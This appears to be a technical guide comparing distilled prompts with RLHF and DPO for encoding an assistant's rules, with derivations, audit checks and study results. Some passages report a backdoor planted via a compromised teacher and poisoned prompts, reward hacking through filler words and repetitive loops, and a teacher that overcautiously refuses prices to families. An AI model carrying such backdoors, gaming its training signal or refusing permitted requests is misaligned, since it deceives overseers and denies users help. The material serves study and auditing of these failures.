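| Retrain when | The model, its weights or the prompt text changes |

The near misses suggest that the token isn't ready. It closes 99% of the gap on group prices, but it also withholds prices from many families who should get one. The model's description of the token omits the price rule, even though the token makes the model follow that rule in 97% of cases. An auditor who relied on the description would have concluded that the token had lost the rule.

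A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. A matching hash shows that the prompt hasn't changed since it was filed, but not that anyone trained the token on it. To check that, an auditor can repeat the training from the record and compare the two tokens' results on each rule. Comparing the vectors themselves is less useful, because Kuratov and colleagues found that different random starting points lead to very different vectors for the same passage.

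The removal test should always pass on a frozen model. If it fails, something else is affecting the answers, such as an adapter, a leftover cache or a different version of the weights. The test is therefore an easy way to check the server as well as the token.

Changing the model requires retraining the token, because a vector has an effect only through the layers that process it. A vector of 4,096 numbers won't fit a model whose embeddings have 3,072, so that mistake shows up immediately. But if the new model's embeddings are the same size, the server will load the old vector without an error, and the behavior may change unnoticed. Before loading the token, the server should compare the model's hash with the one in the record. If they differ, it can send the prompt on file as plain text until a new token has passed every test in the record.

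## Choosing between a distilled prompt and preference fine-tuning

Distilling a prompt is closely related to preference fine-tuning, because it is a special case of the reinforcement learning in RLHF. But an audit record like the hotel's starts from a written prompt, and preference fine-tuning has no such prompt to record, so distillation seems the natural choice when someone has to check the result.

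### The reward inside a prompt

RLHF adjusts a model π to maximize

E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) )

where x is the request, y is a whole answer, r is the reward and p is the original model. The weight β determines how much reward the model has to gain to justify moving away from the original. Without the KL term, as Korbak points out, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the best model is

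π*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

On-policy distillation of a prompt c minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the prompted model:

KL( π(y | x) ‖ p(y | c, x) ) = E_{y∼π} [ log π(y | x) − log p(y | c, x) ]

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the same term, here log p(y | x), inside the brackets. This leaves the value unchanged but splits it into two parts:

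KL( π(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) ) − E_{y∼π} [ log ( p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ) ]

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the reward

r(x, y) = log ( p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) )

The reward is positive for answers that the prompt makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Suppose a prompt moves answer A from a probability of 0.2 to 0.6, and answer B from 0.8 to 0.4. The rewards are ln 3 = 1.10 for A and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for B. Reweighting the original probabilities gives 0.2 × e^1.10 = 0.6 and 0.8 × e^−0.69 = 0.4, which are the prompted model's probabilities. The table shows why the student stops there:

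| Student's probability of A | Average reward | KL from the original model | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original model) | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 (prompted model) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.15 | −0.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 |

Human comparisons could lead to the same model. RLHF trains a reward model so that the probability of people preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The two rewards differ by 1.79, which corresponds to people preferring A in 86% of comparisons. If annotators chose A that often, reinforcement learning with β = 1 would also end at 0.6 and 0.4.

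RLHF developers can choose β, while ordinary distillation fixes it at 1. Yang and colleagues lift this restriction by multiplying the reward by a factor λ. In the example, λ = 2 gives A a probability of 0.9. Scaling the reward this way produces the same mixture that *DIAL* uses to set the strength of an instruction. In tests on mathematics and coding, λ values above 1 improved on standard distillation, and some student models outperformed their specialist teachers.

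### Where the equivalence stops

The derivation applies to the probabilities of whole answers, whose rewards are the sums of their tokens' rewards. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* divides each answer's loss by its length, which gives errors in long answers less weight. For example, an error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, while an error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 2.5 nats over 50 tokens. The long answer's total loss is twice the short one's, but its length-normalized loss is only a fifth as large. The choice between the two losses matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly, since an exact match brings both to zero.

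Practical training departs from the derivation in other ways. According to *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026), the usual update treats the text before each token as fixed, so it doesn't account for how an early token changes what the student writes later. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, but they got their best results with forward KL, to which the identity doesn't apply.

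Korbak separates alignment into two steps, choosing the distribution a model should have and training the model to approach it. Distillation and RLHF can share the training step. They differ mainly in how they choose the target distribution, since distillation takes it from a prompt that anyone can read and RLHF takes it from a reward inferred from preference comparisons.

Distillation also relies on what Shenfeld and colleagues call the in-context assumption, that a model with the right context already behaves almost like the best model reinforcement learning could produce. They checked this on a tool-use task, where a relevant demonstration raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. A demonstration nearly gives the model the answer, so a page of rules is a harder test of the assumption.

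### Does a written target make auditing easier?

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that each comparison in a preference dataset records which answer someone preferred, but not why. An annotator might choose a reply about refunds because it is more accurate, more polite or longer. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two standard preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, such as length and tone, and only slightly in the values they expressed. Someone could read thousands of these pairs without learning which rules they will teach a model.

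Reconstructing the rules afterwards works only partly. Clifford and colleagues had language models write principles to explain the choices in three datasets, then had a judge model use 30 of the principles to predict new choices. The judge was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement among the annotators, which no list of principles could predict.

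The text of a distilled prompt is written before training, and version control can show when each rule changed. An auditor can also measure what one rule contributes by removing it from the teacher's prompt. Suppose a reply that quotes a group price has a probability of 0.02 under the hotel's full prompt and 0.40 without the rule on group prices. The rule then contributes ln(0.02 / 0.40), or −3.0, to that reply's reward. Isolating one rule's contribution is harder with a reward model, because it is often unclear which comparisons the model learned the rule from.

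However, the student learns the teacher's interpretation of the text, which depends on the teacher's earlier fine-tuning, often including preference data. In the same experiments, two different models agreed on which answer a principle favored 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated judgments by one model. The preferred answer also depends on how the principles are combined. A language model weighing the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote over the principles on 73% of choices, which rose to 78% after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles. These figures come from judging pairs of answers and don't measure how much distilled models would differ, but they suggest that the same prompt can produce different training targets with different teachers. The audit record should therefore identify the teacher's exact weights.

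The teacher's prompt may be chosen for its effect rather than written as a statement of rules. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* searches for text that activates safety reasoning the model already has. A reader can't assume that such text describes what the student will do.

A teacher can also pass on behavior that the prompt doesn't mention. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that combined a compromised teacher with poisoned training prompts. The student learned harmful behavior that appeared only after a trigger, and it became better at refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent. *Imprinting* (2026) tests a subtler route, training students on correct answers to science questions written by teachers that either accept or avoid harm. It reports that distillation can shift the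 student's behavior even though the training data contains no harmful requests. Both risks should be smaller when the teacher is the student's original model with a prompt added. In any case, the trained weights are hard to read, and the available tools miss many hidden behaviors.

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. A hotel manager might recognize a warm reply without being able to define one. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests having annotators record why they prefer an answer and whether the choice depends on context. An operator could also put example replies in the teacher's prompt, but auditors would then have to infer the reasons from the examples, much as they do with preference comparisons.

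Distillation makes the intended rules easier to inspect than ordinary preference data does, but it does little to do the same for the trained model. Models trained either way therefore need the same behavioral tests.

### Training both ways on one safety policy

The best direct comparison dates from June 2026. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a written safety policy. A strong language model wrote harmful requests that would violate the policy, and a filter kept those for which the policy changed the student's behavior most. Its score for a request x is

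s(x) = average log p(student's answer | x) − average log p(teacher's answer | x)

where both averages are per token and use the probabilities of the student, which doesn't see the policy. If its own answer averages −0.4 and the teacher's averages −1.9, the score is 1.5. A high score means that the student strongly prefers its current answer to the one the policy calls for. Training then used on-policy distillation with reverse KL, for 50 steps of 128 requests.

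The reinforcement learning baseline used GRPO, which samples several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model that had the same policy scored the answers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks (lower is better), followed by the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model fully answered (higher is better).

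| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3 / 92.0 | 31.5 / 94.4 | 23.9 / 96.4 |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2 / 68.8 | 19.3 / 85.2 | 7.5 / 82.4 |
| Fine-tuning on safe example answers | 5.6 / 73.2 | 8.0 / 81.6 | 3.7 / 80.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the policy | 5.6 / 79.4 | 7.5 / 82.0 | 3.5 / 86.2 |
| Distillation of the policy | 4.7 / 90.0 | 7.0 / 88.8 | 3.0 / 90.4 |

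Distillation and reinforcement learning stopped attacks almost equally well, differing by less than one point. The distilled models' answer rate on harmless requests was 4 to 11 points higher. That test has only about 250 harmless questions, so the smallest gap could be due to chance, but the largest probably isn't. General ability was about equal or slightly better with distillation.

The filter may explain more of this result than the training method does. On one benchmark, attacks on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 12.4% of the time with the filter and 25.9% of the time when Wu and colleagues chose requests at random instead. The rate for reinforcement learning was 13.2%. If reinforcement learning used unfiltered requests, the filter could account for distillation's whole advantage in safety.

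The distilled models also behaved differently from the prompted ones. Attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 19.3% of the time with the policy in the prompt and 7.0% after distillation. One likely reason is that the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's during training, so the target kept changing, and the reward in the derivation changed with it. The students also refused fewer harmless requests than the prompted models did, probably because they trained only on harmful requests, so nothing in the training pushed them to copy those refusals.

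Both methods started from the same written policy, so the study compares two ways of training on a text. It doesn't test whether written rules work better than human preference comparisons.

In an older comparison, reinforcement learning outperformed context distillation on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters generating the preference data. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, generated one answer with a prompt that encouraged a principle and another with a prompt that discouraged it. They trained a preference model on many such pairs and then used reinforcement learning. The distillation baseline was a 2022 method, so the result is weak evidence about newer on-policy versions.

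### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They describe a persona, such as a humorous or caring assistant, in about ten first-person statements and give these to a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. DPO then uses the teacher's answers as the preferred examples and the student's answers without the statements as the rejected ones.

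In a further stage, the student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on both. The table shows averages over 11 personas. The score for staying in character is the F1 of a classifier that guesses the persona from a reply that follows a first reply written by the original model. The last two rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent.

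| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in character, DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Stays in character, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than after DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The full method clearly improves on its DPO stage, but the study didn't compare it with RLHF on human preferences. The answers in each DPO pair also differ in more than the persona, because GLM, a larger model from another family, wrote all the preferred ones. The student may have learned some of GLM's general style, and having GLM answer without the persona statements would show how much.

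The trained models also changed in ways that the statements don't mention, so an auditor can't predict every change just by reading the statements. Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between two traits to express 25,000 times and inferred its preferences from those choices. Training on a persona suppressed opposing traits, which they interpret as learning the spirit of the text. They report little effect on general ability except with a deliberately harmful persona. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with one benign persona and 47.4% with another.

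### SteerLM and labels for several qualities

SteerLM, introduced in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF, works more like control tokens. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers train one model to predict people's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and humor, then use it to label a larger set of answers. They then fine-tune the language model with these ratings in its input. At run time, an operator can ask for high helpfulness and low humor, which a single reward score doesn't allow.

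*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method didn't ensure that answers matched the requested ratings. The revised version trains the model to approach a target distribution for the ratings *a*:

p(y | a, x) ∝ p(y | x) · p(a | x, y)

This has the same form as the distribution a "good" tag selects in conditional training. It also matches the RLHF solution with β = 1 and a reward of log p(a | x, y), so rating labels, rewards and prompts can all reweight the original model's answers.

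The comparison with preference fine-tuning is limited. In a dialogue experiment, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a model conditioned on written feedback had about the same perplexity as a DPO model, while a SteerLM model had very high perplexity. The SteerLM training procedure was modified for this experiment, so the result may not apply to the original method.

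### How each method goes wrong

A model trained on a reward can learn to raise the score without doing what the developer wanted. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training an assistant to increase predicted user retention. With one loss function, predicted retention rose, but the assistant's replies collapsed into a repeated filler word. A reward that is good enough for choosing among ordinary answers can still fail when training pushes the model toward unusual ones.

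DPO has a different weakness, which is that it can favor answers nobody compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that its loss can be at a minimum even when the preferred answer has a probability of only 0.1, if the rejected answer has zero. The other 0.9 can then go to an answer outside the comparison. In the review's example from a standard preference dataset, GPT-4 preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with 28% ties.

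In distillation, the student can copy a teacher's mistake exactly. For example, a hotel's prompt might forbid quoting prices to groups of more than 12, and the teacher might wrongly refuse to quote prices to any family. A student that copies this behavior exactly will have zero KL divergence from the teacher, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. Testing the student on requests that fall just outside the rule the operator intended can catch it.

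A student can get worse as it gets closer to its teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher to imitate a third model, which represented the truth, and then trained a student on the teacher. With a fixed set of training answers, the student could keep getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the third model. Generating new answers during training largely prevented this, and the variety of the data was the most important factor.

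On-policy training can also be gamed, because repetitive text can lower the loss. In mathematics experiments with Qwen3 models, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, saw the share of student answers containing repetitive loops rise from 16.8% to 48.4%. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Once an answer starts looping, the teacher also assigns high probability to the loop continuing, so the student matches it easily. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence had fallen by a factor of 63, so an operator watching only the loss would think training was going well. Correcting the largest disagreements between student and teacher in both directions raised accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3% and made answers much shorter.

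Wrong labels cause the most direct errors. *EOPSA* uses a label to decide which instructions the teacher gets, so if a harmful request is labelled "benign", the teacher gets instructions to answer completely and not refuse. Mislabelled control tokens likewise teach the model to produce bad text in its good mode. But these errors are the easiest to check, because a person can read a sample of the training text beside its labels.

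### A decision table

Both preference fine-tuning and some forms of distillation can be possible without direct access to the weights. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's interface, using 438 preference pairs per pass through the data. Where a provider allows supervised fine-tuning, an operator can also train on a prompted model's answers with the prompt removed. Matching the prompted model's full output probabilities usually requires running the model on one's own servers.

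The choice also depends on how well people can write the rules down. Wu and colleagues assume a clear policy and leave conflicting guidelines and policy updates to future work. Preference data can also have gaps. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) built DPO datasets for 49 written values from existing comparisons, but dropped other values because too few comparisons covered them.

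The table gives a starting choice for each situation. "Either" means that the answer doesn't change the choice.

| Rules | Must the operator be able to switch them off? | Access to the model | Must outsiders inspect the rules? | Starting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change often | Either | Any | Either | Cached text prompt, published if outsiders need it |
| Stable, easy to write | Yes | Own server | Either | Learned token or separate adapter distilled from the text |
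| Stable, easy to write | No | Full weights | Either | On-policy distillation, with the text, queries and results for each rule on file |
| Stable, hard to write | No | Full weights | No | RLHF or DPO on human comparisons |
| Stable, hard to write | No | Full weights | Yes | Preference fine-tuning with recorded reasons, plus a published prompt for firm prohibitions |
| Stable | No | Provider's fine-tuning service | Either | Text prompt for firm rules, with fine-tuning for style |
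| Stable, based on a property that software can label | Yes | Control of training | Either | Control tokens, with the labelling rule and its error rates on file |
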